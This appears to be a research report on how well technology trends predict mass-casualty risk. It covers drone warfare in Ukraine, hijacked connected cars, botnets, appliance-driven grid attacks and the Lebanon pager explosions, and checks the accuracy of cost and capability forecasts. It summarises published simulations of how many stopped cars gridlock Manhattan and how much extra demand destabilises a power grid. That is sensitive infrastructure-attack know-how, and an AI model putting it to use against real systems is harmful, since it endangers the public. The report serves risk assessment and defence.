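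RUSI's numbers come from Ukraine's armed forces and interviews with Ukrainian officers. Officers have little obvious reason to understate their success, unless they are asking for better weapons. Another Ukrainian officer later claimed that 20 to 30% of long-range drones got through, according to Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia's billion-dollar air defenses* (2026). The difference from RUSI's numbers may reflect weaker defences, easier targets or more generous counting. The Kyiv Independent reported that by May 2026 Ukraine could hit even heavily defended targets around Moscow.

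Russia claimed to have intercepted 8,973 drones in May 2026. If that was 70 to 80% of the total, as the officer's percentages imply, between about 2,200 and 3,800 got through. Russia probably exaggerates its interceptions, so the real number could be lower. Defence Blog concludes that 1,800 to 2,700 struck their targets, but it mistakenly applies the officer's percentages to the intercepted drones, a count that already excludes the ones that got through.

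Volume can make up for a poor success rate. Ukraine launched over 1,000 long-range drones in August 2024 and about 7,000 in March 2026. If 10% had reached their targets in both months, the number arriving would have risen from about 100 to 700. Plichta, in *Precise Mass in Action*, studied the campaign up to January 2025 and found that it did Russia severe harm even though air defences could shoot the drones down. According to Reuters, as cited by Defence Blog, strikes in spring 2026 forced refineries with about a quarter of Russia's refining capacity to stop or cut production. That is serious economic damage, but it is weak evidence of how many people such drones could kill.

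Turchin's claim that defences lag behind new weapons fits the early part of this history better than the later part. RUSI reports that close to 70% of Ukraine's guided rockets hit their targets in 2022. The rate fell to around 30% in the next two years and was often close to 8% in 2025, as Russian crews learned to track and engage the rockets. RUSI adds that good intelligence and a suitable mix of weapons can raise hit rates again, and that Russia was firing interceptors faster than it could make them.

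Small drones went through a similar cycle. Armies jammed the radio link between pilot and drone, so manufacturers changed the links. When jamming spread to the new links, manufacturers introduced software that guides the last part of the flight and control by fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam. Defenders also began using interceptor drones. According to Molloy, each round of changes took weeks rather than months or years.

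Turchin expected better jamming to push designers towards autonomy. It did to some extent, but fibre-optic control also overcame jamming without removing the pilot, so armies have continued to recruit operators. Ukraine created new military specialisms for them and a separate branch for uncrewed systems, and Russia announced its own branch in June 2025, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025).

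Russell and his co-authors argue that autonomy removes the limit on how many drones can be used, but the war in Ukraine hasn't tested this because most of its drones still have pilots. Founders Pledge notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus had considered whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025, and that the question resolved "no". It also mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and fires.

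### Range and delivery

Larger drones have passed the 1,000-kilometre range that Turchin thought drones would need to pose a global threat. Defence Blog reports that the Ukrainian FP-1 has a demonstrated range of up to 1,600 kilometres, and TechRadar reports that Ukrainian drones have struck targets more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia. President Zelensky announced in June 2026 that the makers of the FP-1 could achieve a range of 3,000 kilometres.

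In June 2025 Ukraine also got around the short range of small drones by moving them into Russia and launching them near the bomber bases it attacked. The bases were far beyond the range of any FPV drone launched from Ukraine. The security council's statement calls this "operation Web" and cites it as proof that drones can work deep behind enemy lines. An assessor who correctly calculated the drones' range from their batteries, but assumed they would be launched from Ukrainian territory, would have judged the bases safe.

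Turchin partly anticipated this by allowing for larger carrier drones. Still, the attack doesn't show that anyone could deliver millions of drones this way. It needed secrecy, and every extra shipment gives the defender another chance to discover the plan. It also targeted a handful of fixed sites, whereas an attack on a population would have to reach people spread across a country. RUSI observes that the elaborate methods Ukraine has used to get past Russian air defences can rarely be repeated.

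### Attacks by non-state groups

Turchin thought it more likely that many small states and terrorist groups would each build drones for local fights than that one superpower would build a vast army of them. His main evidence was an attack on a Russian base in Syria at about the time the first "Slaughterbots" film appeared. Relying on a single press report, he wrote that 31 home-made drones, costing about $200 each, did millions of dollars' worth of damage. He reported no deaths. He also cited Islamic State's use of consumer drones to drop bombs on troops.

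These cases support Scharre's view that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude weapons, but not the larger fear, which Turchin attributes to Tegmark, Russell and Walsh, that individual terrorists could buy thousands or millions of killer drones on a black market. No non-state group has come close to killing enough people with drones to meet the thresholds for a catastrophe.

Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce small lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction. Such drones have since been mass-produced for ordinary warfare, so there are now far more of them than when he wrote. Molloy counts 118 countries with armed drones but also gives a figure of just over 40 for 2024, so the two numbers are probably based on different definitions.

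Governments still control some of the trade. Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones only in July 2026, for a shipment to the US Army. Even so, there is less reason than in 2018 to expect a shortage of drones to hold terrorists back.

### Turchin's conditions in 2026

Turchin's condition about conflict includes cheap mass manufacture and an arms race, and both now exist. It is harder to judge whether swarms have been used against large civilian populations. *Drone Saturation*, a brief from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes Russia's attacks with Shahed long-range drones as part of a "punishment strategy". Such attacks are a form of strategic use, but they fall far short of an attempt to exterminate a population.

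| Condition | Record to late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A basic drone costs less than 10 dollars, perhaps less than 1 | No sign of an armed drone at this price; long-range models cost at least 20,000 dollars | Unmet |
| Superintelligence arrives at least several years after software as good as a self-driving car's fits on a small drone | No superintelligence yet; some small drones can guide themselves for the last part of a flight | Unmet so far |
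| Drones can travel over 1,000 kilometres | Larger drones have reportedly struck targets more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia | Met |
| Drones outnumber protected targets and get past defences | About 10% reached well-defended targets in 2025; one officer claimed 20 to 30% overall in 2026 | Partly met |
| Manufacture is cheap, conflict is intense, and someone uses swarms against large civilian populations | Millions of drones a year and an arms race, but no campaign of extermination | Partly met |

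Scoring the conditions separately makes the projection look more accurate than it is, because a single drone would have to meet several of them at once. The drones that meet the range condition cost at least 2,000 times Turchin's price limit. His budget of 100 billion dollars would buy at most 5 million of them, or one for every 2,000 people in his calculation.

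## What do self-driving cars and connected devices show about moving from one demonstration to mass harm?

An attacker using drones has to buy them and get them to the victims. Cars and household electronics are already where people live, and their owners have paid for them. If an attacker could take control of these machines over the internet, production and delivery would no longer limit an attack as they do in the drone calculations.

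The usual argument begins with a demonstration in which a researcher remotely takes over one device. Millions of other devices run the same software, so an attacker could supposedly take over all of them at once and use them to kill a great many people. People who make this argument often leave the claim about killing unstated, although the security flaw would not be a catastrophe without it.

The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave the example of tricking self-driving cars into misreading a stop sign, according to Roy Choudhury in *Malicious use of AI could turn self-driving cars and drones into weapons*. That could cause crashes at one junction, but an attack on a whole country's cars would have to go through something they share.

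### The Jeep recall

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed that they could control a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. They turned off its engine while it was moving (Fortune, 2015). The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, then recalled roughly 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to update their software, reportedly under government pressure (Matthews, *Jeep Hack*, 2015).

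The recall supports the claim about shared software, because the flaw was in an entertainment system that Fiat Chrysler had also fitted to pickup trucks and sports cars. Research on a single Jeep therefore revealed a flaw in a range of models. The recall covered 1.4 million vehicles that might have had the flaw, but the demonstration involved only one. Fiat Chrysler said that no criminal had ever remotely hacked one of its vehicles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. When it recalled another 7,810 vehicles in September, it said it knew of no injuries. The company had an interest in saying so, though many unexplained engine failures would have been hard to hide.

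Miller and Valasek had given Fiat Chrysler their findings in advance, so the company had a fix ready. At first, owners had to download it themselves or visit a dealer, according to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*. That would probably have left many cars vulnerable for months. A change to the network was much faster. The company said this change had closed the researchers' route by 23 July, the day before the recall, according to *FCA Recalls 1.4 Million Cars Over Hacking*.

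An attack that reaches every car through one network therefore gives defenders one place to stop it, but they have to know about the flaw. A criminal would not have warned Fiat Chrysler, and the company might have learned of it only when cars began to stop.

### The Manhattan simulation

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) simulates what would happen if an attacker made many cars stop at the same moment. It deliberately leaves aside how an attacker would do this. When stopped cars happen to line up across every lane, nothing can pass.

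They first simulated a three-lane road, using established models of how drivers follow one another and change lanes, and stopped a random share of the cars. Traffic came to a complete halt in about 85% of the runs. The runs covered every share of stopped cars from none to all, so 85% isn't the probability of gridlock in a real attack.

The researchers then derived a formula for the chance of a complete blockage. Take a two-lane road one kilometre long with n stopped cars in each lane. There are n × n pairs of cars that could form a barrier, and each pair has about a 2.8% chance of standing too close together for another car to get between them. The chance of at least one barrier is:

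P = 1 − (1 − 0.0278)^(n²)

The chance of a blockage, P, is about 22% with three stopped cars in each lane and about 64% with six, which the paper rounds to 60%. Doubling the number of cars nearly triples the chance because it quadruples the number of pairs. Harm can therefore grow faster than the number of devices, whereas most scale-up arguments assume the two grow in proportion. The formula closely matched the simulations and the recorded positions of real drivers.

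When the model is applied to a street map of Manhattan, it predicts that the road network will break into disconnected pieces at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre per lane. That is roughly 30% of all vehicles in moderate traffic, or 10% of the number that would fill the streets bumper to bumper. With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars, more than 95% of streets stay open, but in one run 2,500 cars blocked over 70% of the roads in a single neighbourhood.

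Vivek and colleagues estimated that each of the four largest manufacturers had made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. They put the chance of splitting the city at over 40% if an attacker stopped all of one manufacturer's cars at rush hour, and at over 95% if the attacker stopped all the cars from two manufacturers.

These estimates treat everything a manufacturer has sold as one target. The Jeep flaw affected only certain models, mostly from 2013 to 2015, and the 1.4 million vehicles in the recall were well under 1% of those on American roads. If they had been spread evenly, stopping all of them would have fallen far short of the 10 to 30% that the simulation requires. Many older cars also have no internet connection. Vivek and colleagues estimated that the United States had just over 40 million connected vehicles in 2019, a minority of the total. Their share has presumably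 grown since, so the assumption is becoming less unrealistic.

The study shows that access to hospitals and fire stations falls sharply once the network splits, but it doesn't estimate deaths. Some people would probably die waiting for an ambulance, and the number would depend on how quickly police and drivers cleared the roads, which the simulation leaves out. The simulation also can't be checked against a real case, since New York's records show at most about 30 simultaneous traffic accidents. Still, a traffic jam in Manhattan could be a serious emergency and fall far short of Maas and colleagues' threshold of a million deaths, which is more than half the borough's population.

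### Driverless cars and ordinary lorries

An attacker could in principle steer a driverless car at people as well as stop it, but there are far fewer driverless cars than connected ones. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had 4,000 cars in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), or about one for every 10,000 connected vehicles on American roads in 2019.

Forecasters expected driverless cars much sooner than they arrived. In 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that the company would have robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it did not. Someone who used forecasts like his to predict when an attack with hijacked cars would happen would have expected it years too early.

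Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). To meet those targets, it would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks and then more than double it again in the following year.

The cars are also spread out. Bloomberg estimates that the largest metropolitan fleet, in San Francisco, has over 1,200 cars covering more than 860 square kilometres (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Even if all of them stopped in Manhattan, a far smaller area, they would be about half of the 2,500 cars below which the simulation showed little effect on the city as a whole.

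Attackers don't need autonomy to use a vehicle as a weapon. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed dozens of people. As with drones, autonomy would let one person use many vehicles at once and from a distance, though it wouldn't make any one vehicle deadlier.

If each hijacked car killed 100 people, a million deaths would take 10,000 cars, or two and a half times Waymo's fleet in October 2026. A toll of 100 is higher than that of the Nice lorry attack and very generous for a much lighter vehicle. If the company keeps to its plan, its fleet will pass 10,000 cars in 2027, so the supply of cars won't be a barrier for long. Killing 100 people with each car would be much harder, because each would have to find its own dense crowd and people would leave the streets once they understood what was happening. Waymo could also try to shut down the fleet.

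### Botnets

Attackers have already taken control of huge numbers of smaller devices. A botnet is a group of such devices that someone controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. Criminals mostly use botnets for denial-of-service attacks, in which the devices send so much traffic to a website or network that it can't serve its real users.

The operators of Mirai, the best-known early example, gathered about 600,000 devices within a few months, according to Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) in *BlackIoT*. In October 2016 attackers used hijacked devices against Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find websites, making many popular sites unreachable for hours. *IoT-enabled Distributed Cyber-attacks on Transmission and Distribution Grids* (2017) cites the attack as a warning for power companies.

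Later botnets are much bigger. In late 2025, one called Aisuru/Kimwolf launched the largest attack yet disclosed, at 31.4 trillion bits per second. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) reports that it used more than 2 million Android devices, mostly cheap televisions. The attack lasted 35 seconds and was blocked automatically by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* describes no major disruption.

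Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack* dates the record to 19 December, during a campaign against telecoms and IT companies. The Hacker News dates it to November and reports a lower peak for the December campaign, so the two reports may conflate separate attacks.

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the infrastructure behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The US Justice Department (2026) counted over 3 million infected devices and said some victims had lost tens of thousands of dollars. The security company Qrator Labs found that an even larger botnet had grown from 1.33 million to 13.5 million devices in about a year (TechRadar, *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*, 2026).

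| Botnet | Date | Devices | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 2016 | About 600,000 | Popular websites unreachable for hours |
| Aisuru/Kimwolf | Late 2025 | Over 2 million | Record attack, blocked automatically |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | March 2026 | Over 3 million | Extortion, and losses of tens of thousands of dollars for some victims |
| Botnet tracked by Qrator Labs | Early 2026 | 13.5 million | 40-minute attack on a betting company |

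The number of devices in the largest botnet rose more than twentyfold in under ten years, but there is no public record of anyone dying in these attacks. A hijacked television can send data, but it can do little harm to the person watching it. Hijacking more televisions gives the attacker more traffic, which a well-equipped defender can absorb. Cloudflare says its network can handle 500 trillion bits per second, about 16 times the traffic in the largest attack on record.

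Many targets have much less protection. Cloudflare (2026) warns that a far smaller attack can knock most unprotected data centres offline, and that the after-effects of a short burst can last for hours. The company sells protection, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but an attack that disabled a hospital's systems or an emergency telephone line could plausibly kill people. The death toll would depend on which service failed and for how long, and hardly at all on whether the botnet had 3 million devices or 13 million.

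Law enforcement's effect on the botnets is harder to judge. The authorities acted against the four botnets in March 2026. Cloudflare blocked about 130 attacks of more than a trillion bits per second in the first quarter of that year, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that the fall in the third quarter may reflect the authorities' action, but such attacks had risen sixfold in the quarter right after it. New variants of Mirai have also appeared, ten years after the original.

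### Appliances and the power grid

A botnet might do more physical damage if its devices used a lot of electricity. Soltan and colleagues examined what could happen if an attacker who already controlled many air conditioners, water heaters and similar appliances switched them on or off together.

A power grid has to supply as much electricity as people are using at each moment. When demand suddenly rises, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal level, which is 60 cycles per second in North America. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the shortage gets worse. Extra demand can also overload transmission lines. When one line fails, its current moves to others, which may then fail too.

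Soltan and colleagues simulated both dangers. In a small model of the western American grid, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of demand. They calculated that about 210,000 air conditioners could produce that 1% rise, which is one in each of 1.5% of Polish households.

The paper's figure for the western grid is easy to misread because it describes a small model of that grid. The paper estimates that raising demand by 30% would take 90,000 air conditioners at 1,000 watts each, or 90 megawatts, so the model's total demand is only about 300 megawatts. The real western grid is hundreds of times larger, and an attacker would need proportionally more appliances.

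*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) simulated the same kind of attack with more of the grid's existing protections. It included the delays before generators and overloaded lines disconnect, as well as load shedding, which automatically cuts off some customers, but not hospitals, to keep the rest supplied. The simulation also alternated between the first seconds after an attack and the slower effects on transmission lines, since each affects the other. Soltan and colleagues had simulated these separately, on different grids.

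The clearest comparison uses a standard nine-junction test grid, which the earlier study had also used. When Huang and colleagues raised demand by 15% without load shedding, all three generators disconnected and the grid blacked out. With load shedding, the grid cut off 15% of demand within seconds, and every generator and line stayed in service.

They then modelled a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 junctions.

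| Study and grid | Change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues, small western model | 30% rise | 90,000 | Every generator disconnects |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland | 1% rise | 210,000 | 263 lines fail and 86% of demand loses power |
| Huang and colleagues, regional grid | 1% rise | 822,000 | No line overloads and no protection activates |
| Huang and colleagues, regional grid | 10% rise | Over 8 million | Grid cuts off 5% of demand, with no further failures |
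| Huang and colleagues, regional grid | 30% rise | About 24 million | Grid cuts off 25% of demand and starts to split into separate regions |
| Huang and colleagues, regional grid | 30% fall | About 24 million | Generators supplying 25% of output disconnect, and frequency recovers |

None of the attacks on the regional grid caused an immediate system-wide blackout. The results differ most sharply from the earlier study's for a 1% rise in demand, and Huang and colleagues suspect a flaw in the Polish model. Operators have to run a grid so that it can survive the sudden loss of any one component. Texas keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve for this purpose, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 megawatts. A grid that collapses after a 1% rise probably wasn't meeting that standard before the attack. Soltan and colleagues also removed a line from their simulation as soon as it exceeded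 its rated capacity, although real lines can carry an overload for some time.

The two studies describe closely similar attacks but use different grids. Huang and colleagues didn't rerun the Polish case with protections, and a confidentiality agreement prevents them from naming their own grid, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work. They also assume that the protections work as designed, though they acknowledge that some past blackouts happened because a device failed to activate when it should have. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah later questioned Huang and colleagues' reassuring conclusion and argued that a better-informed attacker might still cause serious damage.

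Even so, the later study is the better guide to how a grid would respond, because the protections it adds already exist. Leaving them out overstates the risk, just as leaving countermeasures out of a drone calculation does. The two studies also disagree only about blackouts, and neither estimates how many people would die in one.

The botnets of 2025 and 2026 don't contain the missing appliances either, since they consist largely of televisions, routers and cameras. If all 13.5 million devices in the largest one were 100-watt televisions connected to the regional grid, switching them on together would raise demand by 1,350 megawatts, or about 1.6%. That is close to the increase in the case where the grid needed no protection.

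Attackers who have caused blackouts used more direct methods than a botnet of household appliances. Huang and colleagues describe an attack in December 2015 in which hackers entered the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for about three hours. The hackers needed access to only a few important computers.

### The pagers in Lebanon

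Everyday devices have caused mass injury at least once. In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded a day later. The explosions killed dozens of people and wounded thousands. Most of the devices belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, but the victims included children. Israel had arranged for the devices to contain explosives before Hezbollah bought them, and later acknowledged the operation.

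Hacking ordinary pagers could not have produced this result, because they contain nothing capable of such an explosion. Israel had to control part of the supply chain, get the altered devices to the people it wanted to attack, and keep the alterations secret until it used them. An assessor in 2023 who looked only for flaws in pager software would have correctly concluded that hackers couldn't use pagers to injure thousands of people, but would not have foreseen this attack.

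Altering pagers doesn't scale as software does, because someone has to make each device and get it to a victim, while copying a program onto another million devices costs almost nothing. A plot against a million people would need roughly a million altered devices, and it could fail if a single buyer or customs officer took one apart. The attack also wounded far more people than it killed, so counting all casualties could make it seem much closer to a threshold based on deaths than it was.

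### What shared software, updates and security rules change

People have taken over individual devices, including the Jeep and many household products. Botnets show that attackers can control millions of devices at once, although they usually collect them over months and from many brands. There is no publicly known case of anyone taking over a large number of cars on the road. So far, though, controlling millions of devices has not let an attacker kill on a matching scale. The pager attack injured thousands because its planners had changed what the devices could physically do.

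Shared software matters most where one device can already injure people, so cars deserve more attention than televisions. Vivek and colleagues recommend dividing a city's connected cars among separate networks. They estimate that with 20 networks, each serving 5% of the cars, an attacker who broke into one would have less than a 10% chance of splitting Manhattan. Separation works well because blockages increase steeply with the number of stopped cars. It would help less against a flaw in the cars' own software, which an attacker might be able to use on every network.

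Remote updates speed up repairs, which makes small attacks easier to stop. In 2015 Jeep owners had to install the new software themselves or take the car to a dealer, whereas many manufacturers can now send a fix directly to the car. But an attacker who controlled the update system could use it to get into every car it serves, without breaking into each one separately. AI systems that are good at hacking could help both attackers and defenders.

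Regulators have begun to address both problems. United Nations Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and Regulation No. 156 sets requirements for software updates. The European Union applies both to new cars. In 2025 the United States adopted a rule restricting the sale of connected cars that contain certain software or hardware from companies linked to China or Russia. That rule addresses the risk that a government could use its influence over a supplier, which is closer to what happened in Lebanon than to what Miller and Valasek did.

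These rules should make serious flaws rarer and repairs faster, but they don't limit how many cars can depend on one manufacturer's update system. They also apply mainly to new vehicles, so older models without these protections will remain on the road well into the 2030s.

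## How far ahead can a technology trend be trusted?

Turchin's learning curve gave a single future price for drones, with no margin of error. To judge how far to trust such a forecast, an assessor needs to know how accurate similar ones have been. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured this for cost forecasts of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics, milk and beer.

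The study used hindcasts, which are forecasts of a past period made using only the data available before it. For each technology, it extended the trend from six years of costs and compared the result with what the technology later cost. It then moved forward a year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts that reached up to 20 years ahead.

### The error in a cost forecast

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes by a steady average amount each year plus a random shock:

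y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is that year's shock. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps, so a 20% fall counts the same at 400 dollars as at 40. The shocks are permanent, so if a chip shortage raises the cost one year, the next year's change starts from that higher cost, not from the old trend line. On average this model forecast better than a fixed trend line, especially over short periods.

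The model also gives the size of the error to expect:

expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m)

K is the size of a typical yearly shock, t is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend.

The t inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock, so their combined variance grows in proportion to the number of years. This error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend exactly.

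The t²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. The forecaster estimates the trend from m past changes, which include random shocks, and any error in that estimate is repeated in every year of the forecast. If the estimate is off by 3 percentage points a year, the forecast is off by roughly 30 points after ten years. The forecast error grows in proportion to t, so its square grows in proportion to t². A longer record, meaning a larger m, reduces it.

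Suppose a drone costs 400 dollars and its price has been falling by 20% a year. The yearly noise, K, is 0.15 in log terms, so a typical year's change differs from the trend by about 15%. The forecaster has six years of prices, which give five yearly changes, and wants to predict the price in ten years.

The central forecast is 400 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 43 dollars. The sum in brackets is 10 + 100/5 = 30. Multiplying its square root, about 5.5, by 0.15 gives an error of 0.82 in log terms, or a factor of about 2.3. Dividing and multiplying 43 dollars by that factor gives a one-standard-deviation range of about 19 to 98 dollars. The price has roughly a one-in-three chance of falling outside that range.

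The next table repeats the calculation for other periods and for a longer record.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with 5 past changes | Range with 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 dollars | 272 to 377 | 274 to 374 |
| 5 | 131 dollars | 82 to 211 | 89 to 192 |
| 10 | 43 dollars | 19 to 98 | 23 to 79 |
| 20 | 4.60 dollars | 1 to 21 | 1.70 to 12.60 |

The length of the record hardly affects a forecast of next year's price, but it greatly affects a forecast of the price in 20 years. Not knowing the trend accounts for half of the error when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back, and for most of it beyond that point. Farmer and Lafond found that actual forecast errors shrank as they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest they tested in their main comparison.

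The range of 19 to 98 dollars is too narrow, for two reasons. It assumes that the forecaster knows the true size of the yearly shocks, but five changes give only a rough estimate, and allowing for this doubles the expected squared error. It also assumes that shocks are independent, but they tend to come in runs, with one unusually good year often following another. In the hindcasts, the squared errors were about twice what a model with independent shocks predicted. Correcting for both widens the range for the drone to about 8 to 222 dollars.

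This affects the cheap drones that matter most to a projection of mass killing. Under the simple formula, the drone has about a 4% chance of costing less than 10 dollars, Turchin's upper limit, in ten years. With the larger errors and the fatter-tailed distribution that Farmer and Lafond derive for short records, the chance is about 14%, so an assessor who relied on the simple formula would underestimate it by a factor of more than three.

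The noise in the example may also be too small. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies whose costs fell faster had larger yearly shocks. Their linear fit gives a typical noise of about 0.19 for a technology getting 20% cheaper each year.

Even this method is hardly usable for Ukraine's FPV drones, which appeared at the front in 2023. By 2026 a complete record would contain four yearly prices, which give three year-to-year changes. If the forecaster also has to estimate the size of the shocks, the formula gives a finite error only with more than three changes. The forecaster could borrow that estimate from other electronics, but the result would then depend on how similar drones are to those electronics.

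Farmer and Lafond's results may also somewhat overstate how reliable such forecasts are. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, crude oil and refined sugar. Someone forecasting the price of a new weapon can't know that its cost will keep falling. Even among the remaining 53, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast over the longest periods, although the evidence for this is clear only beyond 11 years.

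The paper's example of a longer record is solar panels, whose price fell by an average of about 10% a year over 33 yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would probably keep falling at that rate, but gave a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Even a strong trend, with a record roughly twice as long as is typical in their data, left some chance of no progress in 17 years.

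Basing the forecast on cumulative production instead of time improves it very little. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law on 51 technologies and found that it only slightly outperformed a time trend. Cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate, so it adds little information beyond the number of years that have passed.

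Their test also favored Wright's law because it used the actual figures for later production, whereas Turchin had to rely on a sales forecast that turned out to be many times too high. Farmer and Lafond warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth, so an error in the sales forecast can carry through a learning curve into the price forecast.

Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how many units manufacturers had made before each record began, so they assumed that production had always grown at the record's average rate. For Ukraine's drone output, which rose 900-fold between 2022 and 2025, that method would give an estimate of only about 600 earlier drones and would leave out the consumer industry's manufacturing experience.

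### Forecasts of when a technology will arrive

Many projections give a date by which a machine will exist but not what it will cost. Some evaluators have judged the record of such forecasts to be poor, and others have judged it impressive.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, summarise earlier studies, including one by Fye and colleagues (2013), who checked forecasts that named a year for a technological event. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed if the event occurred between 2014 and 2026. About 38 to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking further ahead did.

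Under this rule, the window widens with the length of the forecast, from three years for a five-year forecast to twelve years for a 20-year one. The success rate still fell by more than half, so a stricter test can't explain the decline.

Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts experts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computing and communications were correct, compared with under 50% in other fields. Albright suggests that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers becoming steadily cheaper and more capable, and only had to expect this to continue.

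Kott and Perconti's own study is closest to catastrophic misuse because it concerns weapons. They collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Three of the five predicted that swarms of armed drones could destroy many ground targets.

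Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts. Each judged only forecasts in their own fields, and every forecast had at least four assessors. A forecast counted as correct if the technology had passed its tests as a complete system, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, anywhere in the world. Assessors could also give partial credit. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best.

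The average score was 0.76 out of 1. The 38 forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, communications and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical technologies, such as guns, vehicles and armour, averaged 0.65. Among individual categories, sensing scored 0.95 and weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50. These results support Albright's finding and suggest that an assessor should trust a forecast about a drone's software more than one about its airframe or explosives.

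Kott and Perconti were the chief scientist and director of the Army's research laboratory, and they argue that long-range forecasts are useful for planning research, so they may have hoped for a good result. But they published the full list of statements, which lets others judge how demanding it was. The statements ranged from bold ones, such as a combat vehicle that moves without touching the ground, to much safer ones, such as the wide use of computers on the battlefield.

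The gap between 14% and 76% comes partly from the rules. The next table applies these rules to an invented forecast, made in 2000, that a machine will be ready in 2020.

| What happens | Fye and colleagues | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|
| Ready in 2008 | Failure, too early | Success |
| Ready in 2018 | Success | Success |
| Ready in 2025 | Success | Failure, or partial credit |
| Never ready | Failure | Failure, or partial credit |

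Kott and Perconti's rule favours forecasters who name late dates, because a forecast also counts as correct if the technology is ready earlier. The rule is reasonable for judging whether a weapon will exist by 2040. But anyone deciding when to start building defences needs a rule like the one Fye and colleagues used, because defences would not be ready for a weapon that arrived twelve years early.

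Kott and Perconti also show how much lenient grading raises the score. Counting every forecast that was at least half right as correct raises it to 81%. Also counting forecasts of technologies that are still under development but that researchers consider promising raises it to 89%, but the score then barely measures whether the predictions came true.

The success rate also depends on what the scorers count. Kott and Perconti removed vague statements and everything about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so their results don't measure how well people predict the weapons that have caused the most concern about mass death. They also didn't count important technologies that no forecaster mentioned. They consider such omissions as serious as false predictions, because a country could face a weapon it had never prepared for.

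All three studies scored technological developments, not the harm that followed. Kott and Perconti separated the two on purpose, because a weapon's use in battle depends on politics as well as engineering. Under their rule, the prediction about drone swarms comes true when a swarm passes its tests, however many people it later kills. An average score of 0.76 therefore does not support a forecast of deaths, which also depend on production, defences and the attacker's decisions.

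### AI capability

Forecasting AI capability is harder than forecasting prices because capability has no natural unit like the dollar or the kilowatt-hour, and the way it is measured keeps changing. Farmer and Lafond describe a mild version of this problem. Unlike a unit of electricity, a television changes from one decade to the next, so the falling price of televisions understates their improvement.

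METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time people need to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks each system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to the AI system. It then fits a curve to the results to predict the system's success rate at each task length.

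The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the system works alone, and the system usually finishes much sooner. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, not the chance on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

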